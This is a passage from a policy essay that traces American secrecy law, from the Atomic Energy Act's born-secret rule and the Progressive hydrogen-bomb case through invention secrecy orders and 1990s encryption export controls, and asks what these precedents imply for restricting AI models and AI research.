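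Later in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, told the commission that it was trying to start fusion by firing laser pulses at pellets of fuel. The same physics could help someone design a hydrogen bomb. With no regulation to rely on, officials returned to a type of contract from the 1950s that paid a company nothing but gave the government a legal basis for controlling its results.

Lasers can also enrich uranium, and the government used the patent system to look for such work. In 1976 the commission's successor asked the Patent Office to pass on applications for lasers of any power if the papers indicated a use in fission, fusion or isotope separation, the technique behind enrichment. The request shows how a rule about bombs can spread to a general-purpose technology. In 1963, staff had already noticed companies building devices for non-nuclear purposes that would also be useful for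 making weapons material.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The courts finally considered the rule in 1979, in a case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced together an account of how the bomb works from published sources and conversations with scientists. On February 27 the managing editor of *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, sent the article to the Energy Department to confirm its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors refused. On March 9 a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication, and on March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction to block it until the case was decided.

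The government did not claim that Morland had seen or stolen any classified document. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that some of the facts were public but found that the article combined them into something new and contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. He conceded that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends.

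Warren then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk". In 1931 the Supreme Court had suggested that the government might suppress news of troop movements in wartime, and Warren likened the article to such news. Eight years before the Progressive case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because it concerned past events and no specific statute was involved.

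The problem with this reasoning is that even a tiny chance of annihilation will outweigh any loss of free speech, so the judge has little reason to ask how large the chance is. Warren had considered appointing independent experts, but concluded that they would only add more conflicting opinions.

Much of the argument took place in secret. The court sealed many of the affidavits, and the editor, Erwin Knoll, said in a Minnesota Public Radio broadcast (1979) that the order also barred comment on whether other published accounts were right. When the *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to search public libraries, Knoll could not discuss what the reporter found. Scientists who filed affidavits thought the basic "secret" filled eleven lines of the manuscript, according to Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive*.

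Meanwhile, the government publicly confirmed the information it was trying to suppress. Government weapons experts normally neither confirm nor deny published accounts of bomb design. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore in an affidavit that Morland had correctly described the basic principles, and the government left the affidavit public. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to ask for an investigation of such releases. Officials classified the letter until March 19, 1980, the day before a House hearing on the case, although national publications had already printed it in full.

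In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. Officials had declassified two government reports on weapons by mistake, and the reports had sat for several years on open shelves in the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The government admitted that one of them revealed all three concepts it called the essential secret. In a second opinion, Warren refused to lift the injunction. He ruled that officials had taken the reports off the shelves once they noticed, and that a mistake did not legally put them in the public domain. Nobody could say whether foreign agents had read them.

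The appeals court declined to hurry, and so did the Supreme Court, which blamed the defendants' own delays. The case then collapsed within days:

1. On August 27 Charles Hansen, a California programmer, sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter containing substantially the same information.
2. On September 15 the government obtained an order stopping a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it.
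3. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not a known recipient, printed it.
4. On September 17 the government gave up.

*The Progressive* published the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to vLex's *The H-Bomb Case*. The defendants bore legal costs of about $250,000.

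No higher court reviewed Warren's order. Warren had found the Act neither vague nor too broad as applied to the magazine, but had not expressly ruled on "born secret", so the constitutionality of "born secret" remained undecided. In a settlement in September 1980, the government released about 95 percent of the sealed papers, and Warren announced that nobody would be prosecuted. The Energy Department told Congress that the law had worked. Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the department's real weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself, and Fygi answered that this "may very well be true". Such a threat mainly affects careful people who ask first, as the magazine had.

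### Secrecy to avoid embarrassment

Judge Warren at least demanded reasons and read the evidence. Most nuclear secrets never came before a judge, and some were unrelated to bombs.

During the wartime project, doctors injected patients with plutonium to see how the body distributed and excreted it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of them because it disclosed no more than the existing guide allowed. In February 1947 a declassification officer at the new Atomic Energy Commission refused, writing that the report would have "a very poor effect on the public" and could bring "a devastating lawsuit", according to *The AEC's Reaction* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which investigated these cases in the 1990s.

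On April 17, 1947, the commission turned this worry into a general instruction. Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to the declassification office at Oak Ridge that it should release no document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In the memo, which Valtin (2012) transcribes, he told officials to classify such documents "secret". Within a month, the declassification office was applying the instruction even to routine checks on plant workers, according to a file note cited on a Department of Energy site.

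The commission also improved its rules for experiments in 1947, when its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required researchers to have a reasonable hope of helping the patient and the patient's documented consent. The plutonium injections had met neither condition. Officials would now declassify reports only on experiments that satisfied the rules, so reports on experiments that broke them stayed secret. The main plutonium report, from 1950, supplied the basis for widespread safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

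Because nuclear information was born secret, an official who feared a lawsuit could keep it hidden just by refusing to release it. Agencies are now banned from classifying information to avoid embarrassment, but the ban does little unless someone outside the agency reads the file and asks why it is secret.

A document can remain little known even after it is formally declassified. A 1950 memo warned that commission officials would face "considerable criticism" over such experiments. According to Deseret News' *1950 Memo Said N-Experiments Were Nazi-Like* (1993), the government declassified the memo in the early 1970s, but only a handful of researchers knew of it until reporters and investigators circulated it in December 1993.

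The openness program of the 1990s had outsiders examine the files. ACHRE spent a year and a half collecting hundreds of thousands of pages and holding public hearings, and published a 925-page report in October 1995, 48 years after Haywood's memo. Its findings, hosted on a Department of Energy site, include the conclusion that officials had weighed more than national security when deciding what to hide. The White House said, in a statement also posted by the Department of Energy, that it had changed rules that kept documents secret for many years longer than necessary. The committee judged that the secrecy, and the dishonesty that followed it, had probably done more damage than the radiation, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

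### Does the Act already cover AI?

A model that can explain nuclear physics might produce Restricted Data without anyone intending it. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Act may well apply. A model's instructions for a nuclear weapon could be Restricted Data even if the model assembled them from public sources, because Warren treated Morland's assembly of scattered facts as a new disclosure. If anyone can download the model's weights and extract the information, the weights might be secret from the moment training put the information there. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what users see, so perhaps only the model's outputs would count as Restricted Data.

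The government would also have to show that the developer had "reason to believe" the data would be used to injure the United States or help another country. Zhang and Henderson think this would be easy. Warren seemed to infer this reason to believe from the danger of the information, and AI companies have publicly warned that their models may contribute to nuclear risks. But the editors of *The Progressive* had more specific notice, which weakens the comparison. Energy Department officials had told them directly that their article contained secrets and would help other countries, while a developer that has only issued a general warning has been told nothing about a particular answer. The precedent is also a single trial judge's order that no higher court reviewed.

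A developer without a clearance cannot easily find out whether the model's answer is right. Officials who know may not want to say, because confirming a design is itself a disclosure, as critics of Brown's affidavit pointed out. The developer may therefore have to filter out information that nobody will identify. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and testing guidance, and note that private conversations might serve a few big labs but not smaller ones. They add that the Act may override state laws on the nuclear dangers of AI.

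### Proposals to classify AI research

Some researchers would go further and write a similar rule for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine letting agencies classify dangerous AI research even when private scientists produced it. They pair this with a requirement that companies get government approval before releasing a model. They reason that advances in algorithms are to AI what nuclear science was to the bomb, so controlling only the finished models would leave the methods free to spread.

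They expect the research rule to be harder to defend in court. Courts have long protected academic research as speech, and commercial research probably gets some protection too. Stopping a scientist from publishing would be a prior restraint, which judges presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Requiring approval for model releases would be easier to defend because weights are probably not speech. But courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects software, a question that arose over encryption in *Bernstein v. United States*. Either policy would need a new statute.

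Mark and Scher think that a court might accept research classification if the government convinced it that AI systems acting against human wishes posed a direct and immediate threat. Warren found that the government had met that test in 1979, but he had only one weapon design to consider and could name the five countries that already had the bomb. An AI paper that makes training cheaper could help a hospital, a weapons laboratory and a spammer. Any catastrophe would depend on many later decisions by other people, so the harm would be hard to call direct or immediate. The lawyers for *The Progressive* also argued that the Act gave citizens no fair notice of what was forbidden, and a ban on "dangerous AI research" would be much vaguer than a ban on bomb designs.

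### What kind of subject can a born-secret rule cover?

Secrecy about ideas has sometimes worked, and the best example predates the Act. In 1940, American physicists agreed among themselves to withhold results that might help Germany. Leo Szilard led the effort, Enrico Fermi later testified in a passage reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. Mark and Scher recount that German scientists got this measurement wrong, turned to heavy water, and never had enough of it.

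The same silence alerted the Soviet Union. According to the House committee, the physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed in 1942 that the leading names in fission had vanished from American and British journals, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Withholding one specific fact hurt a rival that needed it, but the disappearance of a whole field from print showed another rival which research to pursue. An AI rule broad enough to empty the journals would give rivals reason to draw the same inference.

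Scholars disagree about how much nuclear secrecy can teach us about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies do much of the research, the work is digital and hard to detect, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz answers that the comparison can still show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Toby Ord, one of the reviewed authors, argues that ideas would leak even under security as tight as wartime Los Alamos's, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

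The nuclear record suggests that a born-secret rule needs a forbidden subject that people can recognize and a government that knows something others don't. The rule was easiest to defend for bomb designs and hardest for reactors, where it covered a civilian industry and scientists and lawyers steadily complained about it. McMahon's committee admitted in 1946 that its secrets were "secrets of nature" that other countries would discover, so even a good secret only delays them.

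A country that learns how a hydrogen bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium and a large industry to build one, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 controls the materials rather than the knowledge. Some AI proposals therefore treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium, since training a frontier model takes many of them. But limits on chips protect only against people who have to train a model themselves. Someone who downloads the weights already has the finished model, so it makes more sense to control who holds unreleased weights than to control research papers.

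General AI research meets almost none of these conditions. Some narrow AI-related subjects do, such as a working weapon design that a model has produced or a way to exploit an unpatched software flaw. A reviewer can identify these subjects, the harm is specific, and a judge can examine it. Their secrecy would still need an end date, and for a software flaw even the three-year limit that Congress rejected in 1954 would probably be far too long.

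## What happens when a patent application is ordered secret?

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can issue a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the invention and holds back the patent. Each order covers one invention, and officials notify the applicant, so inventors don't have to guess whether their ideas are secret, as scientists do under the born-secret rule. The Act also gives inventors protections that the review of frontier AI models lacks. An order expires after a year unless an agency renews it, and the inventor can appeal and claim payment for the loss.

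A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time. In return, the inventor explains the invention well enough for others to make it, and the government publishes the explanation, where enemies can read it too. Congress therefore gave officials temporary powers to keep some applications secret during the First World War and again on the eve of the Second, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that in 1951 the United States was about to make peace with Japan, which would have released the inventions still under wartime orders. Congress responded by making the powers permanent.

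### From application to order

In July 2007 Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple from Michigan, applied for a patent on a way to protect military aircraft and airliners from heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of the plane. Like all patent applications, theirs went first to a screening group at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

The screeners use the Patent Security Category Review List. The current version is classified, but the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, obtained the 1971 version through a FOIA request. It lists chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators, inflatable rafts and weapons systems that "would bring about a unique result". Nestor found that a 2009 version had the same broad headings, but officials had blacked out nearly everything beneath them. Britain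 published its own list in 2008 with few deletions. The two countries have a reciprocal agreement on secret patents and presumably watch for much the same things, so Nestor doubts that the American deletions are necessary.

Both American lists have a heading for countermeasures, so the Damnjanovics' application was an obvious candidate for a secrecy order. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out the next steps. If the commissioner of patents thinks that publishing a private invention "might" harm national security, the commissioner shows the application to the defense agencies, where each reader signs a dated record. If the head of an agency concludes that publication "would be" detrimental, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. The patent office can decline to refer an application, but it cannot overrule an agency that wants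 secrecy.

The Damnjanovics' invention became secret in 2009. Their lawyer later said that the FBI had visited their home to warn them against disclosing it.

Secrecy orders differ in severity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* breaks down the 356 orders of fiscal year 2024, and USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022) explains the types:

- Export-control orders (145) cover unclassified technology with military or space uses. Inventors can still put the invention to wide use, but may not disclose it in a way that amounts to an illegal export. They may apply for patents in 18 allied countries.
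- Classified orders (94) go to inventors who already have a security agreement with the Defense Department, and who must treat the invention like any other classified material.
- General orders (102) forbid inventors to tell anyone without the commissioner's written consent, though they often come with a permit that relaxes the ban. Inventors with no security agreement typically get this type.

The remaining 15 concerned inventions of foreign origin or came from agencies outside the Defense Department.

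An order covers the invention as well as the application, so an inventor can't publish the idea in any form or explain it to new employees. Inventors who have already told another American about the invention must warn that person about the order. If they told a foreigner, they must not mention the order to them, and must give their name to the patent office instead.

Patent examiners keep examining the application. If they find that it deserves a patent, they tell the inventor and the agency, and suspend the application until the order ends. A person who knowingly breaks an order can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to two years, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. The commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the inventor loses the patent and any claim against the government based on the invention.

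### Renewal and appeal

An order lasts at most a year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency behind it reports that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Act does not limit the number of renewals or require the agency to give reasons.

For the Act's first quarter century, agencies did not even need to renew secrecy orders each year. An order in force during a national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman declared one in 1950, during the Korean War, and it continued until 1978, so the renewal requirement began to apply only in 1979. A 1976 law requires presidents to name the emergency powers they intend to use, which is probably why later emergencies have not suspended renewal.

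Inventors who want an order lifted first petition the commissioner. They might argue that somebody else has already published the idea. According to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the patent office then forwards the petition to the defense agency that wanted the secrecy, which decides whether to lift the order. The office expects about five of these petitions a year, plus about 20 that ask for permission to disclose something or for looser terms.

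If the petition fails, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who heads the department that includes the patent office. This appeal is more independent than the petition because the secretary doesn't answer to the defense agencies. But the inventor may not know why officials chose the application, which makes the order hard to challenge. The Act provides no way to ask a judge to lift the order.

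### How many orders are there?

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The figures through 2024 are the patent office's, published by the Federation of American Scientists. *Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video (Hansen, 2026), gives the 2025 total and the number of secrecy orders on private inventors. The other two 2025 figures are from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an online summary dated 2024 but evidently updated since. They fit the change in the total exactly.

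Officials call an order on a private inventor a "John Doe" order if the government has no property interest in the invention. Of the 776 new orders in the six years, 94 were of this kind. The jump in 2024 came mostly from the Navy, with 168 orders, and the Air Force, with 113. The reason for the jump isn't clear from the published counts.

In each of these years, more than 99 percent of existing orders stayed in force. Even at the 2024 pace of 40 a year, officials would need about 160 years to lift the orders in force now. This doesn't prove carelessness, since a warhead component may be as sensitive after twenty years as after one. But a yearly decision that almost always goes the same way puts little pressure on an agency to reconsider.

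The public has these numbers partly because outsiders ask for them. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted that the patent office had released that year's figures under FOIA.

### Davida and Nicolai

In 1978 the NSA had the patent office order two inventors to keep their encryption inventions secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device for enciphering data. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, had developed the Phasorphone with several partners. It scrambled telephone calls so that eavesdroppers could not understand them.

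Davida's university protested publicly, and officials withdrew the order within about two months. Nicolai and the partners took their complaint to the press, and the NSA gave way later that year. Both orders were early episodes in a dispute between the NSA and academic cryptographers that lasted from 1977 to 1981.

Publicity seems to have worked better for both inventors than the formal appeal does for most people, which is awkward for a law that forbids inventors to describe their inventions. A university with a press office could draw a lot of attention to an order without revealing the cipher. An inventor working alone on a product unknown to reporters has much less chance of getting attention.

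In 1979 the NSA's director said that if "the individual" had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". He may have meant this to reassure researchers, but it also shows a weakness in the Act. Officials could silence someone who tried to patent a cipher, but not someone who published it, even though publication would reveal it to every foreign government at once.

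### What Congress found in 1980

After three days of hearings in 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations issued a report that covered secrecy orders in its first part and also discussed the born-secret rule. Frank Cassell, an assistant chancellor at Davida's university, told Congress he doubted that the executive branch should be able to use a secrecy order to stop a citizen from speaking or publishing.

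The committee concluded that the system was "heavily weighted against private inventors" who worked outside the defense world. It thought they had to choose between publishing their discoveries, which meant losing ownership of them, and applying for a patent, which risked "Government confiscation of their ideas". It judged the right to payment "more illusory than real".

Congress has never overhauled the Act in response. In 1999 it extended secrecy orders to cover the publication of pending applications, because the patent office was about to start publishing applications before granting patents. Its other changes have been small, and the yearly renewal, appeal and payment rules work much as they did in 1952. Some legislators have wanted to widen the Act, and in 2012 a House subcommittee prompted the patent office to ask for comments on extending secrecy to economically important inventions,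 but the idea was never adopted.

### The $63,000 settlement

An inventor can claim payment once examiners have found that the application would otherwise succeed. The claim goes to the agency that asked for the order. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Inventors can also wait to sue until the order has ended and the patent has issued.

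Inventors have difficulty proving their losses because courts want evidence such as customers, licenses or investors, and an inventor under an order can't look for any of them. James Constant, who had designed a radar tracking system, spent two years under an order. A court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and licenses could justify a claim, but after a trial Constant got nothing because the evidence was speculative. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court ruled that inventors must claim under the Act's payment rules, not under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes.

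The Damnjanovics spent five years on the Act's procedures before suing the Air Force in 2014. They asked for compensation and argued that the ban on discussing their invention with possible customers violated their right to free speech. But the government lifted the secrecy order, and the judge agreed with the Air Force that there was nothing to rule on because the restriction had ended.

Nestor calls this a Catch-22. An inventor who challenges an order while it is in force risks prison for saying too much, but the free speech claim ends when the order does. The government may also invoke the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence and sometimes to end a case. A federal appeals court held in 1958 that judges could try these cases behind closed doors, but only if this posed no serious risk to military secrets. Nestor found only two relevant lawsuits that raised free speech,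 and in the other one the plaintiff never managed to identify an order. So no court has ruled on whether the Act allows an unconstitutional prior restraint, even though the Federation of American Scientists (2013) had suggested that orders on private inventors were particularly vulnerable on this point.

The couple settled in December 2015 for $63,000, more than eight years after they applied. Financial Advisor describes this as a rare case of the government paying private inventors for a secret application. For a small sum, the government also ended a lawsuit that Financial Advisor says could have become a fundamental threat to the law.

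### Do the orders do much harm?

Steven Aftergood, who tracks secrecy orders for the Federation of American Scientists, thinks the secret inventions are less remarkable than people imagine. He told Financial Advisor that the ones whose orders officials have lifted are "fairly mundane." One was a method of building a rocket motor case from planks so that it would vent safely in a fire. Its inventors waited more than a decade for a patent, according to Inventors Digest's *Top Secret Patents*. Most orders cover work that the government paid for, done by people who knew that secrecy was part of the job. Hansen has practiced patent law for more than 25 years without encountering a secrecy order. Nestor calculates that orders on private inventors affect less than 0.003 percent of applications.

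Agencies also refuse some inventors' requests for secrecy. An inventor named Farag asked for a secrecy order on a cheap way of enriching uranium, which the application described as useful for making nuclear bombs. The Defense and Energy Departments refused, and Farag sued for $500 million in damages. In 2007 a judge called the threat from someone reading the application "too remote and generalized" to support the suit.

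This is a good reply to anyone who suspects that officials are hiding miracle technologies, but a weaker defense of the Act. Aftergood can only judge the inventions that officials have released, and they may well release the dullest first. Nobody outside knows what the other 6,500 or so are like, and the Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out that officials had not released the criteria either. If the inventions really are mundane, it is hard to see why agencies renew so many of the orders year after year.

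The harm also falls heavily on a few people. In 2000, an inventor named Geer applied to patent a way to track stealth aircraft. Geer eventually persuaded the Air Force to lift its order and received the patent in 2011, but never made any money from it, which Geer blames mostly on the decade of delay. Geer's later application, for a way to track drones near airports, avoids the word "stealth". Secrecy also hurts other researchers, who can't build on work they haven't seen. By one estimate, other inventors cite a patent about 45 percent less often if it spent five years under an order, and the gap does not close after the order ends.

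### Would these protections help an AI developer?

Under a law that copied the Invention Secrecy Act, a developer whose model the NSA's director found to be above the secret threshold would get a dated letter, an official to appeal to and a possible claim for money. But each protection would first need to be rebuilt for AI.

A year is far too long for a secrecy order on an AI model, because at the pace of frontier releases, customers would have left for a rival's product long before the first renewal. The order would have to last weeks. Someone other than the agency that wanted it would also have to approve each renewal, because the patent record suggests that an agency deciding alone will renew almost every order.

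An appeal to the Secretary of Commerce would be worse for an AI developer than it is for an inventor. The secretary has no stake in the Air Force's view of a missile countermeasure, but the Commerce Department sent the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. In a case like that, the secretary would be reviewing the department's own decision. A useful appeal would go to a judge or a cleared panel that could read the test results.

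Compensation looks more promising. A company that already sells a model has sales records, so it could prove its loss far more easily than Constant could. Under the Act, the agency that asks for secrecy also receives the compensation claim and may have to pay it, which gives the agency a reason to consider what secrecy costs others. Officials who had to pay for each month of a restriction would probably look harder at whether they still needed it.

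It is less clear that the government should pay. It doesn't normally compensate a company for keeping an unsafe drug off the market, and a developer whose model helps criminals break into hospitals has a weak claim to the lost profits. The claim is much stronger if the finding was wrong, or if officials restricted one company's model and left an equally capable one on sale. A law could limit payment to those cases and have an outside reviewer decide which cases qualify. Even then, payment would do little for developers who give their models away, since they have no sales to lose, or for customers who relied on a restricted model.

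### The Act as a model for restricting AI research

Several proposals to restrict AI research cite the Act as a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that officials have issued hundreds of orders on cryptography patents over the decades. The treaty it drafts would go well beyond patents, banning research that makes AI more capable without extra computing power and research into more efficient AI chips. It could also cover ways of training AI on consumer hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more tentative, listing the Act, the born-secret rule and export controls as precedents for researchers to study for lessons on protecting new algorithms.

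The Act is a weak precedent for a research ban, mainly because it affects only people who apply for patents. "Computers" is a heading on both the 1971 and the 2009 lists, so an AI company's patent application could be ordered secret today. But companies can instead keep a valuable training method as a trade secret, which the screeners would never see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that companies increasingly leave these advances unpublished for commercial reasons.

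Academics may publish a method before they apply for a patent, and a secrecy order can then do little because anyone can already download the method. American law has long allowed inventors to apply within a year of publishing, and Nestor argues that Congress made this safer when it changed the patent system in 2013.

The courts haven't helped the drafters either. Officials lifted the Damnjanovics' secrecy order before a judge could rule on the free speech question, so after more than seventy years it is still unclear whether the Act's restrictions would survive a constitutional challenge.

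The letter is the feature most worth copying, because an inventor who receives one knows which work is forbidden and from what date. Officials could send the same kind of letter about a particular piece of AI research if they knew the research existed and could say what was dangerous about it.

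## Why did the controls on exporting cryptography give way?

Secrecy orders apply only to inventors who seek a patent, but in the early 1990s any programmer could need a federal license to send an encryption program abroad, because the State Department listed such programs as weapons. The NSA had great influence over who got a license, and exporters could neither see its reasons nor challenge them in court. The born-secret rule and the Invention Secrecy Act survive almost unchanged, but in January 2000 the government gave up most of its controls on exporting encryption.

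Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and engineers measure its length in bits. An attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, about 72 quadrillion. Officials and companies argued for much of the 1990s about how long the keys in exported American products could be.

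### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

For decades the NSA had almost no rivals in American cryptography. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a related system that still protects much of the internet. *Scientific American* described it that August and told readers how to request the full paper.

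In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break the law on arms exports by discussing cryptography at international meetings. MIT stopped mailing out the RSA paper for months while its lawyers considered the risk. Stanford's lawyers worried about two of Hellman's graduate students, so at a conference that October Hellman presented their results while the students stood beside him.

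Meyer's warning relied on the State Department's definition of an export, which included telling a foreigner technical details, even in an American lecture hall. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised President Carter's science adviser that applying this rule to private researchers' ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Few researchers knew of the opinion until 1980, when the House committee that examined secrecy orders took up the matter.

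The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted a law that would let the agency restrain some publications, but he also agreed to negotiate. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group. Its members included the NSA's general counsel and George Davida, whom the agency had silenced with a patent secrecy order two years earlier. In February 1981 the group proposed a voluntary prepublication review:

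1. Authors send the NSA their manuscripts on cryptography before publishing them.
2. If the NSA sees a danger, it asks for changes and explains why, as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can go to a five-member committee. The NSA's director names two members. The president's science adviser names the other three from a list drawn up by the president of the National Academy of Sciences.
4. The committee gives advice, and the author remains free to publish.

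Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA could do its job without restraints on outside research. Most of the others accepted the scheme as better than a statute, and the NSA put it into practice.

The review took authors little effort, since many already mailed drafts to colleagues and could add the NSA to the list. It also didn't let the NSA stop anyone determined to release a paper. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers, and Xerox complied. But a copy of the paper had reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

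### How software became a munition

Scientists could now mostly publish their ideas, but the government still controlled exports of working encryption software. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president lists military goods that nobody may export without a license. The State Department ran the list, and its section on auxiliary military equipment covered software that could keep information secret.

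A company could ask the State Department to transfer responsibility for its product to the Commerce Department, which controls civilian goods with possible military uses and was much easier to deal with. State consulted the NSA, whose view usually decided the matter. The published regulations offered a fast route for mass-market software that met "specified criteria", but did not list them.

Companies negotiated the limits on what they could export. In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed with the NSA that products using the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys of up to 40 bits would get quick approval. The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own standard since 1977, could generally be exported only to banks and to foreign branches of American companies.

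Many companies therefore made two versions of their products. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, read a message protected by the export version after eight days of trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

Weakened cryptography also stayed in use after the policy ended. The rules had imposed a 512-bit limit on the RSA keys used to set up a connection, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted keys that short. An attacker could trick a modern browser into using these weak keys, which American officials had insisted on more than fifteen years earlier.

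Anyone who guessed wrong about the rules risked prosecution. Phil Zimmermann wrote the free encryption program PGP in 1991, and other people soon copied it around the world. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years over a possible illegal export. They dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why.

### Three lawsuits

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included the source code of several ciphers (the text that programmers write, which a computer translates into instructions). Officials said he didn't. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and they ruled that it was a munition, saying that a computer could easily turn its files into a working program. A foreigner could therefore buy the book and type in the code, but couldn't receive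 the disk without a license.

Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued. Judge Charles Richey dismissed the case in March 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defense article, so Richey would not consider whether the disk belonged on the list. He rejected Karn's free speech claim, reasoning that officials cared about what the disk could do and not about any idea it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, and the case ended without a further ruling on the merits.

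Daniel Bernstein was more successful. As a mathematics student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1992 he asked whether he could publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department classed both as munitions, but withdrew its claim over the paper in 1995, after he had sued.

In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech, and that December she struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority applied a 1965 Supreme Court ruling on film censorship, which required that censors decide quickly and that courts be able to review their decisions promptly. The encryption rules failed because officials could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and because applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

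That opinion never became a precedent. In September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and the judges sent the case back without deciding it. Bernstein tried again in 2002, but a judge dismissed the suit the next year because the government no longer posed a definite threat to his work.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a license to export the electronic version. A trial judge upheld the rules in 1998, finding that source code was mainly functional. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed the ruling, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.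 The court did not decide whether the controls were lawful, and left the lower court to consider the new rules.

*Junger* is therefore the ruling that still stands. It would help a researcher who wanted to publish AI code more than a company that wanted to release a model's weights, because people don't read weights to learn ideas.

### A committee that read the secret evidence

Critics of the controls were often told that they would change their minds if they knew what officials knew. In 1993 Congress asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the national science academies, to study encryption policy. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired a 16-member committee that included Hellman and Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA. Thirteen of the 16 members obtained clearances and received classified briefings.

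The committee published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* in May 1996. Its members with security clearances concluded that classified details mattered for particular operations, but that the public could understand the policy and reasonably debate its future using only unclassified information.

They did not call for an end to all controls. They accepted that wider use of encryption would make spying harder, but still recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export and licensing more transparent. Their conclusion was hard to dismiss because its signers included people who had spent their careers in government and had read the secret evidence.

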